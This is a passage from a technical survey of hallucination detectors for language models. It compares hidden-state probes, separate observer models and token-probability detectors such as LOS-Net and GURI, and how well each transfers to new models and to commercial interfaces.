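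The advantage over training-free methods varied widely, however. On TriviaQA, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that ACT-ViT beat the best probability score by more than 0.11 with Llama-3-8B, but Dardini and Calegari measured 0.832 for ACT-ViT and 0.830 for perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that Dardini and Calegari limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves fewer filler words to dilute an average probability. A developer whose model gives short factual answers may gain little from either design, so it is worth checking a probability score before collecting activations.

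These comparisons don't test ACT-ViT's frozen backbone on a new model, but results from ActMap give a related reason for caution. ActMap summarises each hidden coordinate over the course of the answer and averages neighbouring coordinates, so that every model produces a 12 × 32 × 128 array. Averaging gives the arrays the same shape but doesn't make their entries correspond across models. Dardini and Calegari tested transfer across datasets, tasks, models and model sizes, and state that some of the results were near chance.

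CHORD appeared only in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it. Its results need replication more than ACT-ViT's do, because they are much better than those of earlier zero-shot detectors and have not been fully explained.

### Bridges fitted without labels

A developer who has a good detector for an old model but no labels for the new one can instead fit a map from the new model's hidden states to the old model's. The developer can run both models on the same unlabelled texts and fit the map by regression, as Chuang and colleagues did for attention features. The old detector then runs on the mapped states, and the developer no longer needs the old model.

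The evidence for bridges comes from closely related models. Duan mapped updated versions of a model back to the original, and Chuang and colleagues mapped one size of Llama-2 to another. The representations of separately trained model families differ by more than a rotation, so a linear bridge between them would probably work less well.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a bridge works. Suppose hidden states vary with a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that reflects the topic and 1 along a direction that reflects correctness. A bridge that reproduces the topic perfectly and loses correctness entirely still explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, but a detector using its output would do no better than chance. A better check is to compare the detector's scores on the old model's real states and on the reconstructed ones, as with attention features.

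The same approach could remove the need for labels in ACT-ViT. A developer could train a new adapter to match the outputs of an existing one on shared texts, instead of training it to predict errors. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained their adapters only on labels, so their results don't show how well this would work. The two models' tokens would also have to line up, because the backbone takes a grid of tokens as input rather than a single state.

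Any such bridge is meant to reproduce what the old model computes when it processes the new model's answer. With a perfect fit, the detector would give the same score as if the old model had processed the answer itself.

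## Letting a second model read the answer

A developer who still has the old model doesn't need a bridge, because the old model can process the new model's answer directly. Using the old model as an observer avoids the near-chance scores that probes get when they are moved from one model's internals to another's. It is still uncertain how much an observer's hidden states reveal about an answer written by another model, the generator.

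### The procedure

1. Choose an open model as the observer, and collect labelled answers from one or more generators.
2. Place each answer in a fixed template, after its question and any supplied documents. If the template uses chat markers, they should be the observer's, not the generator's.
3. Split the text into tokens with the observer's tokeniser.
4. Run the observer over the whole text once, without generating anything, and keep the hidden states of the answer's tokens.
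5. Train a probe on those states.
6. Process each new answer in the same way and apply the probe.

Rathmayr and colleagues give the observer the retrieved passages, the question, and the word "Response:" followed by the answer. They tokenise the answer separately, with a space in front, so that its beginning always splits the same way. They average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer, leaving out the context tokens because these are the same for faithful and unfaithful answers to one question. Before fitting a logistic regression, they compress the average to 512 principal components. Without this step, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. With it, the gap was about 0.01.

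Small mismatches can spoil the scores without causing an error. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the observer at a different numerical precision than in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. They also truncated inputs longer than 4,096 tokens from the right, which removes the answer before any of the documents because the answer comes last in their template. A developer with long documents can avoid this by shortening the documents instead.

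A detector that scores individual tokens needs labels for the observer's tokens, which may not match the generator's. The usual solution is to store each label as a range of characters. In "The capital of Connecticut is Bridgeport", the error covers characters 31 to 40. If the observer splits the name into "Bridge" and "port", both tokens overlap that range and are labeled as errors. *External Observers May See More Clearly* also distinguishes the first token of an error from the tokens that continue it, so under its scheme only "Bridge" would count as the start.

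The observer needs one extra forward pass, which is much faster than writing the answer because it processes all the tokens in parallel. Rathmayr and colleagues got these results on 2,700 RAGTruth responses from six generators and measured the times on an A100 GPU.

| Observer | AUROC | Time per response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 120 ms |
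| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 198 ms |

The developer also has to keep a second model in memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A probe on the generator avoids both requirements.

One probe worked for all six generators, and leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02. A fixed threshold of 0.5 transferred less well. The best probe's F1 was 0.763 over all the responses but only about 0.40 on the two generators that hallucinated in about 10% of their responses.

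Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported. The probability of "Yes" scored only 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison favours the probe, which learned from 15,090 labelled responses while the prompt used none. LettuceDetect-large, a classifier trained on the same benchmark that uses only the text, scored 0.864, so the hidden states added at most 0.03. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.924, which suggests that they detect different errors.

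A developer without any labels can use the observer's token probabilities instead. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) defines cross-model perplexity as

CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability that the observer gives to the *t*-th of the answer's *T* tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, its cross-model perplexity is 4. A high value means that the observer would have been unlikely to write this answer. An observer probe that doesn't beat this score isn't worth its labels.

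### Invented names and dates in long answers

RAGTruth supplies the documents that an observer needs to check a response. Obeso and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the observer has only its own knowledge. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B write long answers to prompts that asked for as many names, dates and other specifics as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked each entity as supported or not. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each model's answers and ran all five detectors on all five models' test answers. Each entity received the highest score among its tokens.

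When a detector read another model's answers, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. Detectors of this type scored about 0.87 to 0.90 on their own models' answers, so one that starts at 0.88 keeps roughly 89% to 95% of its margin above chance. Even on their own models, the best detectors caught only about 70% of the invented entities in long answers at a 10% false positive rate.

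These detectors combine a linear probe with LoRA adapters. If the same model also generates the answers, the adapters can change its output, so Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to limit this. If a separate model only reads the answers, the developer can train its adapters for detection alone.

Larger observers did better on every generator's answers. Obeso and colleagues point out that larger models also have larger adapters, which may explain part of this. All the detectors did better on answers from smaller generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because a large generator states correct facts that a small observer can't verify.

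Errors in the labels could produce the same pattern. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the annotator found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If it made random mistakes at the same rates on real answers, a perfect detector would score 0.82 on a generator that invents 40% of its entities but only 0.72 on one that invents 15%. The actual detectors scored higher, so either the annotator is more accurate on real answers or the detectors have learned some of its mistakes. Either way, a generator that makes few errors can look harder to monitor than it is.

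Labelled answers from one model can also be used to train a detector on another. A detector on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether it was trained with Mistral's answers or Llama-3.1-8B's, with differences of at most 0.02. A developer can therefore start with the labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues have published.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* makes the stronger claim that an observer can be better than the generator at finding the token where an error begins, even if the observer is smaller. But the generators' own detectors, which the observers had to beat, were weak. Their best F1 scores for these first tokens were 0.35, 0.34 and 0.28 on the three generators, and the test set for one generator contained only 57 such tokens.

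### Short answers and the size of the observer

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) reports a similar exchange on short answers to TriviaQA questions. Its detector inserts a few extra vectors into the observer's input, as if they were tokens. Training adjusts these vectors and a linear probe but leaves the observer's weights fixed. With five vectors of width 4,096, the detector has 5 × 4,096 + 4,097 = 24,577 trained parameters.

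Each detector learned from 10,000 of its own model's answers. On the same model, it scored as follows.

| Model | Ordinary linear probe | Prompt embedding probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 |

Mrykhin and Malykh then ran each detector on the other models' answers, and added Gemma 3 12B to test transfer between families. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B. Detectors built on small models generally did worse on answers from strong models, although they remained fairly competitive. They conclude that the size of the model reading the answer matters more than whether that model wrote it.

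A larger model may help only if the detector can make use of its size. In the table, ordinary probes do slightly worse as the models grow, while prompt embedding probes do much better. Each row also changes the generator, so the table doesn't isolate the observer's effect, but developers shouldn't assume that a simple probe will work better on a larger model.

Changing the task hurt the detector's performance far more than changing the generator. With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and observer, Mrykhin and Malykh trained the detector on two of three datasets and tested it on the third. It scored 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on medical questions and 0.516 on mathematics problems.

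### Sentences that contradict their source

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used Gemma-2 models as observers to detect contextual hallucinations. They appended a continuation to a source text and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop. For news articles, they had GPT-4.1-mini write both faithful sentences and false ones containing an invented detail. The third dataset, ContraTales, contains short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier fact, as when a bald character goes for a haircut.

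On the news datasets, the probe's F1 was 0.97 and 0.99, and a probe trained on one of them lost little when tested on the other. On ContraTales, the 9-billion-parameter observer reached 0.75 and the 27-billion-parameter observer reached 0.84. If half the stories end in a contradiction, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so the smaller observer's result is modest.

The probe may partly measure whether a sentence adds something new. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least hallucinated were consistently repetitive. They also added the probe's direction to a model's hidden state as the model began to write a summary. Pushing towards "hallucinated" produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries and repetition in under 5%. Pushing the other way produced hallucinations in 35% and repetition in 84%. The probe did well on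 news summaries with invented details and worse on ContraTales, where a faithful ending can also be new, as a detector of novelty would.

Observers can improve without further labels. O'Neill and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter observer on 1,000 correct story endings, then refitted the probe on the original labelled data. The probe's F1 on ContraTales rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

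An observer is most useful for errors that the generator makes with confidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer and then an equivalent one in all 15 further attempts. Detectors that rely on disagreement between attempts can't find these errors. Semantic entropy, one such detector, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors.

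Tan and colleagues add an observer, which they call a verifier. They train one probe on the generator's hidden states and another on the verifier's, both at the answer's last token, and combine the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × verifier's probe

They choose λ, between 0 and 1, on labelled validation data. If the generator's probe gives a risk of 0.2 and the verifier's gives 0.8, a λ of 0.5 gives a combined score of 0.5. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B, or Llama-3.1-70B when Qwen2.5-14B was the generator. Adding the verifier raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082 across four generators and two datasets.

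They also tried different verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions. The generator's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The generator's hidden states still help when the verifier is small, but they add almost nothing when it is large. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination doesn't use them. A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier may therefore lose little by having no access to the generator.

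Tan and colleagues recommend a large verifier from a different family. The evidence for using a large verifier is much stronger than the evidence for using a different family. At similar sizes, the verifier from the other family was better by only about 0.01, on one dataset and one generator.

### Falsehood or traces of uncertainty

Two explanations fit most of these results. The probe may detect that the text is false or unsupported, because it conflicts with the observer's knowledge or with the supplied document. Or the probe may detect traces of the generator's uncertainty in the wording, such as a vaguer phrase or a rounder number. If the developer changes generators, a probe that depends on these traces could fail on a model that writes its guesses in the same style as its facts.

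In some of the experiments, the text probably contains few traces of uncertainty. O'Neill and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to invent details for their false news sentences, so those sentences don't reflect doubt about the facts. Neither do the true and false sentences on which Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA. But text written to order can contain other clues to whether it is true. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that detectors can rely on word choice in HaluEval, a common benchmark, because of how it presents correct and hallucinated answers. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their invented sentences may contain similar patterns.

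The self-consistent errors are better evidence because the generators made them naturally. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times shows little sign of uncertainty, and a short answer has little room for hedging. If the verifier's probe depended on traces of uncertainty in the text, we would expect a probe on the generator's hidden states to work better, because those states should record the uncertainty more directly. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the probes on the two largest verifiers scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than the generator's probe.

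*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that a response's text can reveal a coming error before the answer is stated. One test used 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe on the model's hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple surface features of the text. But a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text predicted correctness better than the surface features did, and across questions the hidden states did not beat it. The signal in the text might be uncertainty, an early mistake in the reasoning, or the difficulty of the question.

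Question difficulty alone can explain much of a second model's success at predicting whether an answer is correct. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on hidden states computed from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on other models generally did about as well as probes on the model itself. Their input contained no answer, so they couldn't have detected a false claim or uncertain wording in it. They work because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

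When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A generator's hidden states thus seem to contain some information about its factual errors that an observer can't get from the question alone. An observer that also reads the answer may recover some of that information.

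A larger observer knows more, but it may also be better at noticing hedged wording, and the results of Obeso and colleagues don't show which explains its performance. One way to separate the two explanations is to test probes on the 904 false details they inserted into paraphrased Wikipedia passages to check their annotator. A probe that flags these details must be detecting something other than a model's uncertainty while answering a question. The fairest test would replace a correct name with an equally common wrong one and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so that the wording gives no clue to the error.

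### When the observer fails

If the probe detects falsehood, it can only work on topics the observer has information about. With an old or small observer, the probe may flag a correct but obscure fact as invented, and the observer has no information about events after its training. The problem grows as generators improve, unless the developer also replaces the observer and trains a new probe on it.

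The observer's own knowledge matters less when it is given a document to check the answer against. In the study by Rathmayr and colleagues, observers that differed almost fivefold in size scored only 0.015 apart. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven observers on five hallucination datasets. The largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest, but their AUROCs fell within 2.3 percentage points of each other, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama did better on RAGTruth than an 8-billion-parameter one. The ContraTales results suggest that a capable observer is still needed when the contradiction takes some reasoning to find.

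The observer can also share the generator's error. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong and are either both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions. Both models are then wrong on 20% of questions, so the observer would fail on two thirds of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would fail on only 30% of them.

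Two models failing on the same question is less serious than both giving the same wrong answer, because an observer with a different answer may still recognise the generator's as false. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had consistently repeated an error. That figure comes from a single pair of models from different families, and the larger model probably makes fewer errors overall, so two more similar models could share more errors.

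*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. Detectors therefore struggle when a model recalls a wrong answer in the same way as a correct one, which happens more often on popular topics. Popular topics are also where two models trained on similar text have probably learned the same misconceptions. In that case a larger observer may not help, and the developer needs to check the answer against an outside source.

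## Detectors that need only token probabilities

A developer who can't read a new model's hidden states may still be able to get its token probabilities, because some companies return them with the text. Using these probabilities avoids most of the mismatches that prevent a probe built for one model from working on another. For example, the second-highest probability is the same kind of quantity in any model, whatever its width, depth or number of heads, so a detector that uses it can run on a new model unchanged. The detector may still be inaccurate, because the same probabilities can accompany correct answers in one model and wrong answers in another.

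### What the detector receives

At each step, a gray-box detector receives the probability of the emitted token and the probabilities of the *K* most likely candidates, usually with their text. The candidates matter because the emitted token's probability is ambiguous on its own. If it is 0.5, one other token may hold the remaining 0.5, or fifty tokens may hold 0.01 each. A token with probability 0.1 could be the most likely of many candidates, or the model could have sampled it despite a much more likely alternative.

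### Confidence scores as a baseline

The simplest gray-box detectors need no training. Li and colleagues divide them into scores computed from one answer and scores computed from several. Single-answer scores include perplexity and self-evaluation, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "False" as the risk score. Multiple-answer scores include length-normalised entropy, which averages the negative log probability per token within each sampled answer and then averages over the answers. Two samples with averages of 0.2 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.4.

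Token-probability scores make a good baseline for transfer because they have no fitted weights to carry over, but someone still has to choose how to summarise the probabilities. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best choice varies. On IMDB with Llama-3-8B, the mean probability scored 0.73 and the minimum 0.57. On Movies with Mistral-7B, the minimum logit did best, at 0.66. Using labelled answers from the target to pick the best summary gives the baseline an advantage that a zero-shot detector doesn't have. A developer without labels has to choose the summary in advance.

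### LOS-Net

Bar-Shalom's group, which also developed ACT-ViT, built LOS-Net to learn from the probabilities instead of summarising them with a fixed formula. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the probabilities at each step from highest to lowest and keep the first *K* (1,000 in most of the experiments).
2. Add the emitted token's probability *p* and its rank, which is the number of tokens with a higher probability. LOS-Net rescales the rank to a value *s* between −1 and 1 and computes *ps***w**<sub>1</sub> + *p***w**<sub>2</sub>, where **w**<sub>1</sub> and **w**<sub>2</sub> are learned vectors.
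3. Pass the whole sequence to a small transformer with about a million parameters, which returns one score.

Sorting the token probabilities solves the problem of mismatched vocabularies, because the detector's third input, for example, is always the probability of the third most likely token. Sorting also removes the information about which token each probability belongs to.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that LOS-Net can approximate the mean, minimum and maximum probability as closely as desired. The proof shows that weights that do this exist, but training may find other weights, which may not work on another language model.

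When tested on the same model it was trained on, LOS-Net beat every training-free score in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. Its largest advantage was on IMDB with Mistral, where it scored 0.947 against 0.62. A transformer that received only the emitted tokens' probabilities and ranks scored 0.015 to 0.059 below LOS-Net, so much of the gain on IMDB comes from training, and a smaller part comes from the probabilities of alternative tokens.

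LOS-Net was less successful when Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied it to a new model without labels. It detected some hallucinations but did not surpass simple probability scores. They then trained it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on the new model's labelled answers. This version beat the best training-free score in 15 of 18 cases, and it beat a LOS-Net trained from scratch for ten epochs in 16 of 18.

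That comparison shows that the old weights are a useful starting point, but a developer could also train the new LOS-Net to completion. Full training uses more than 300 epochs and typically takes under an hour, while the shorter procedure takes less than a minute. Both use the same labels, so the shorter procedure has been shown to save only computing time, typically less than an hour.

LOS-Net did transfer without labels on a different task, detecting whether a book excerpt had been in a model's training data. In 10 of 12 transfers, it beat the other methods that don't need a reference for comparison. All the models read the same excerpts in that test, whereas in hallucination detection each model writes its own answers.

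### Two answers with identical probabilities

Suppose a model is asked the Connecticut question in two slightly different prompts and answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" both times. The probabilities, which are invented for this example, are the same at every step, but the candidates after "is" differ.

| Probability after "is" | Candidate in the first answer | Candidate in the second answer |
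|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (emitted) | Hartford | Hartford |
| 0.30 | Bridgeport | the |
| 0.10 | Stamford | called |

In the first case, the model gives substantial probability to two wrong cities. In the second, the alternatives could lead to "the city of Hartford" or "called Hartford", which mean the same thing. Perplexity, entropy and LOS-Net receive identical inputs in both cases, so they must give both answers the same score.

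Goldshtein and colleagues designed GURI (Gray-box Uncertainty Representations with Identity) to use this difference. Different models divide text into different tokens, so GURI first converts every candidate into a common form:

1. Take the candidate's text and split it again with one shared tokeniser, from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.
2. Look up a fixed vector of 3,072 random numbers for each resulting piece. Average the vectors and scale the result to length 1. This is the candidate's identity code.
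3. Join the code to the candidate's log probability, and use a small neural network to turn the two into one number. A second network does the same for the emitted token.
4. Pass these numbers to a transformer like LOS-Net's, which predicts whether the answer is factual.

Training adjusts the networks and the transformer but leaves the random codes fixed. Each code identifies a candidate, so "Bridgeport" gets the same one whichever model proposes it. Two unrelated codes are almost perpendicular. If two candidates each split into two pieces and share one, their codes have a cosine of about 0.5.

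Random codes contain no information about meaning, yet they outperformed Phi-4-mini's own word vectors in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because only the random codes were scaled to length 1. Still, the result is surprising if GURI works by distinguishing rival facts from paraphrases, since vectors that capture meaning should help with that.

The design also makes such comparisons difficult. Step 3 reduces each candidate to one number before GURI compares it with the others. The first network gives "huge" the same number whenever its log probability is the same, even though "huge" is a paraphrase if the model wrote "big" and a contradiction if it wrote "tiny". GURI may therefore learn mainly that certain tokens suggest a hallucination when they appear as alternatives. A variant that keeps a longer vector for each candidate can compare candidates more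 directly, but it did not consistently improve results.

### GURI on the model it was trained on

Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B, with *K* = 10. The models received only the question on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and the question with a passage on NQ-WC (Natural Questions with context). Over the nine combinations of model and dataset, GURI averaged 0.791, LOS-Net 0.721 and the best confidence score 0.602. GURI beat LOS-Net in all nine, by an average of 0.101 on NQ-WC, 0.074 on HotpotQA and 0.035 on TriviaQA.

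On GPT-4.1, GURI averaged 0.718 and LOS-Net 0.674. GURI did better on HotpotQA (0.701 against 0.642) and NQ-WC (0.736 against 0.655) but slightly worse on TriviaQA (0.718 against 0.725).

Most of the benefit comes from the alternative tokens the model didn't choose. A version of GURI without the emitted token's identity did as well as the full detector or slightly better. A version with only the emitted token's identity scored 0.005 to 0.03 lower than the full detector but still beat LOS-Net.

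### Transfer between the three open models

Each detector then ran on the other two models' answers to the same dataset, without labels from the target model. In the table, same-model scores are averages over the three models, and transfer scores are averages over the six transfers between them. The table uses one selected run per detector, so its same-model scores differ slightly from those above.

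| Dataset | Target's confidence score | LOS-Net, same model | LOS-Net, new model | GURI, same model | GURI, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.768 | 0.559 | 0.836 | 0.678 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.605 | 0.807 | 0.717 |
| NQ-WC | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.546 | 0.754 | 0.681 |
| Average | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.570 | 0.799 | 0.692 |

When transferred to another model, GURI retained 64% of the margin above chance it had when trained and tested on the same model, while LOS-Net retained only 30%. GURI beat the target model's own confidence score in 17 of 18 transfers, and LOS-Net did so in seven. In five transfers, GURI even beat a LOS-Net trained on the target model.

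The only failed transfer was from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, where GURI scored 0.497, compared with 0.689 in the opposite direction. Goldshtein and colleagues confirmed that the identity codes had loaded correctly but couldn't explain the result. A developer without labels would have had no warning of the failure.

LOS-Net's drop in performance when moved between models shows that the same token probability can mean different things in different models. Suppose model A always opens its answers in the same way, while model B varies its openings when it knows the answer and uses a stock phrase when it doesn't. The mean probability of the first word and the answer word can then detect hallucinations in A but fail in B, because the stock phrase raises the mean when B doesn't know the answer.

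| Answer | First word | Answer word | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 |
| Model A, wrong | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Model B, correct | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.650 |
| Model B, wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

Model B's wrong answer looks more confident than its correct one. Something similar may have happened on HotpotQA, where LOS-Net scored 0.436 on Gemma when trained on Llama and 0.779 when trained on Gemma.

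Token identities may transfer better because the same alternative tokens are associated with hallucination in several models. They may also reveal what the question is about, since a list of candidate years or cities shows what kind of answer it needs. GURI could then score well just by recognising hard questions. Goldshtein and colleagues compare GURI with confidence scores and LOS-Net, neither of which can use this shortcut.

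### New datasets

GURI's advantage mostly disappears when the dataset changes along with the model.

| Change of dataset | Model | Confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Same | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | New | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |
| Between NQ-WC and the other two | Same | 0.591 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Between NQ-WC and the other two | New | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.510 |

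With a new model and a new set of trivia questions, GURI tied with the confidence score on average. It did better in seven of the 12 transfers, but individual scores ranged from 0.432 to 0.733. Someone adopting a new model for a new use would do as well with a confidence score, which needs no training data.

Detectors transferred to or from NQ-WC performed near chance even on the same model. Unlike the other two datasets, NQ-WC supplies a passage, so the kind of error changes as well as the questions. The results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

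### What still depends on the model

GURI rescales the emitted token's rank *r* to 1 − 2*r*/*V*, where *V* is the size of the model's vocabulary. A token with rank 5,000 gets 0.69 with Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 0.93 with Qwen2.5-7B's 152,000. This difference didn't matter in the tests on open models, because those models always emitted the most likely token, which has rank 0 and a rescaled value of 1. It could matter for models that sample unlikely tokens, or for an observer reading text that another model wrote.

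Scaling the log probabilities is a greater obstacle. For the open models, Goldshtein and colleagues subtracted the mean log probability over the whole vocabulary at each step and divided by the standard deviation. If a candidate has a log probability of −0.1, and the vocabulary has a mean of −18 and a standard deviation of 3, the input is about 6. A company's interface returns only the top candidates. If these have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, the input for the same candidate is about 3, so a detector trained on open models would receive values unlike those it was trained on.

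Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI separately for GPT-4.1 and tested transfer only among the open models. Their results therefore don't show that a detector trained on an open model works on a closed one, which is the transfer a developer would most want. A developer planning this transfer should scale the training data using only the candidates that the closed model's interface returns.

Goldshtein and colleagues filled empty candidate slots for GPT-4.1 with a log probability of −10<sup>9</sup>. Just one such value among ten brings the mean to about −100 million. Leaving empty slots out of the calculation avoids this.

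### Problems with the labels

A response counted as factual if the reference answer appeared anywhere in its text, ignoring capitalization. A refusal therefore usually counts as a hallucination, and a response can pass by repeating the right phrase from the supplied passage without answering the question. Short reference answers can also match inside other words. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and "no" appears in "know" and "north". A detector given the candidate words could learn that responses with "Yes" and "No" among the candidates usually pass. LOS-Net isn't given those words, so this flaw could exaggerate GURI's advantage.

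The open models also kept writing after their answers ended, because Goldshtein and colleagues turned off the normal stopping rule and every response ran to exactly 100 tokens. Both the labels and the detectors used all 100 tokens, so a response was labeled factual even if a correct name appeared only in the extra text.

The extra text probably weakens the confidence scores too. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the best one reached only 0.551, far below what Dardini and Calegari found for perplexity on short answers from a larger Llama, although the models and labels differ. Beating the confidence score in 17 of 18 transfers would be more convincing if the responses had ended right after the answers.

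### Which providers return token probabilities

A developer using an open-weight model can record probabilities for the whole vocabulary and combine them with internal features. Commercial models provide less of this data, and their most capable versions may provide none.

According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the interface returns up to 20 alternatives per token, with their text, but may return fewer. This suits GURI, but LOS-Net would need a *K* much smaller than 1,000. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that LOS-Net still works well with small values of *K*. If the emitted token is outside the top 20, the interface returns −9999 in place of its log probability. One such token in a 100-token answer lowers the average log probability by about 100, so developers should treat this value as missing.

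These detectors don't apply when a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, and some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off.

| Model | Can reasoning be off? | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Possible only with reasoning off |
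| GPT-4.1 | It has no reasoning mode | Available until the model shuts down |

Turning reasoning off to get probabilities may also make the answers worse, so the developer could have more errors to detect. GPT-4.1, the closed model in GURI's tests, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

Even a documented option may not work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the emitted token's log probability but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, received empty lists whenever they required the answer to follow a fixed data format. Developers should therefore test the exact settings they plan to use.

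Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that Google had added log probabilities for the chosen token and its main alternatives to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Google Cloud's documentation suggests that a low value can indicate a hallucination. However, a user moving to Google's newer Interactions interface reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that the log probability settings were missing there. If an interface returns only text, the developer can use an observer model's token probabilities instead.

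## Building a detector that still works with partial access

A company may return token probabilities for one model and only text for another, and even a developer who runs an open model may be unable to read all its internals. Most detectors take a fixed list of inputs and can't run properly when some are missing. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), for example, joins three groups of inputs into one list for a small neural network: changes in the hidden states between layers, changes in attention between layers, and token probabilities. If the software can't supply the attention changes, the developer has to fill in those values somehow or train another detector.

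### What can be missing

Hidden states may be available from only some layers, for example because storing them all takes too much space. A detector that compares layers can then receive misleading values. Alansari and colleagues read every second layer and measure the cosine similarity between consecutive layers in this sample. If a hidden state turns by 20° between layers 2 and 4 and by another 20° in the same direction by layer 6, each step has a similarity of 0.94. But if layer 4 is missing and the developer compares layers 2 and 6, the similarity is 0.77, which looks like an unusually abrupt change.

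Anchored probes that join all layers have a similar problem. In the earlier case with three layers of lengths 1, 2 and 10, the angle between two examples was 58° with all three layers, but it is 0° without the longest. Recomputing the anchors from the remaining layers doesn't help, because the probe learned from angles that included the missing layer.

Attention weights are often missing because the software never stores them. For a layer with 32 heads, the full matrix takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000, according to Volodichev and colleagues. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, avoids storing the full matrix by processing it in small tiles and discarding each one.

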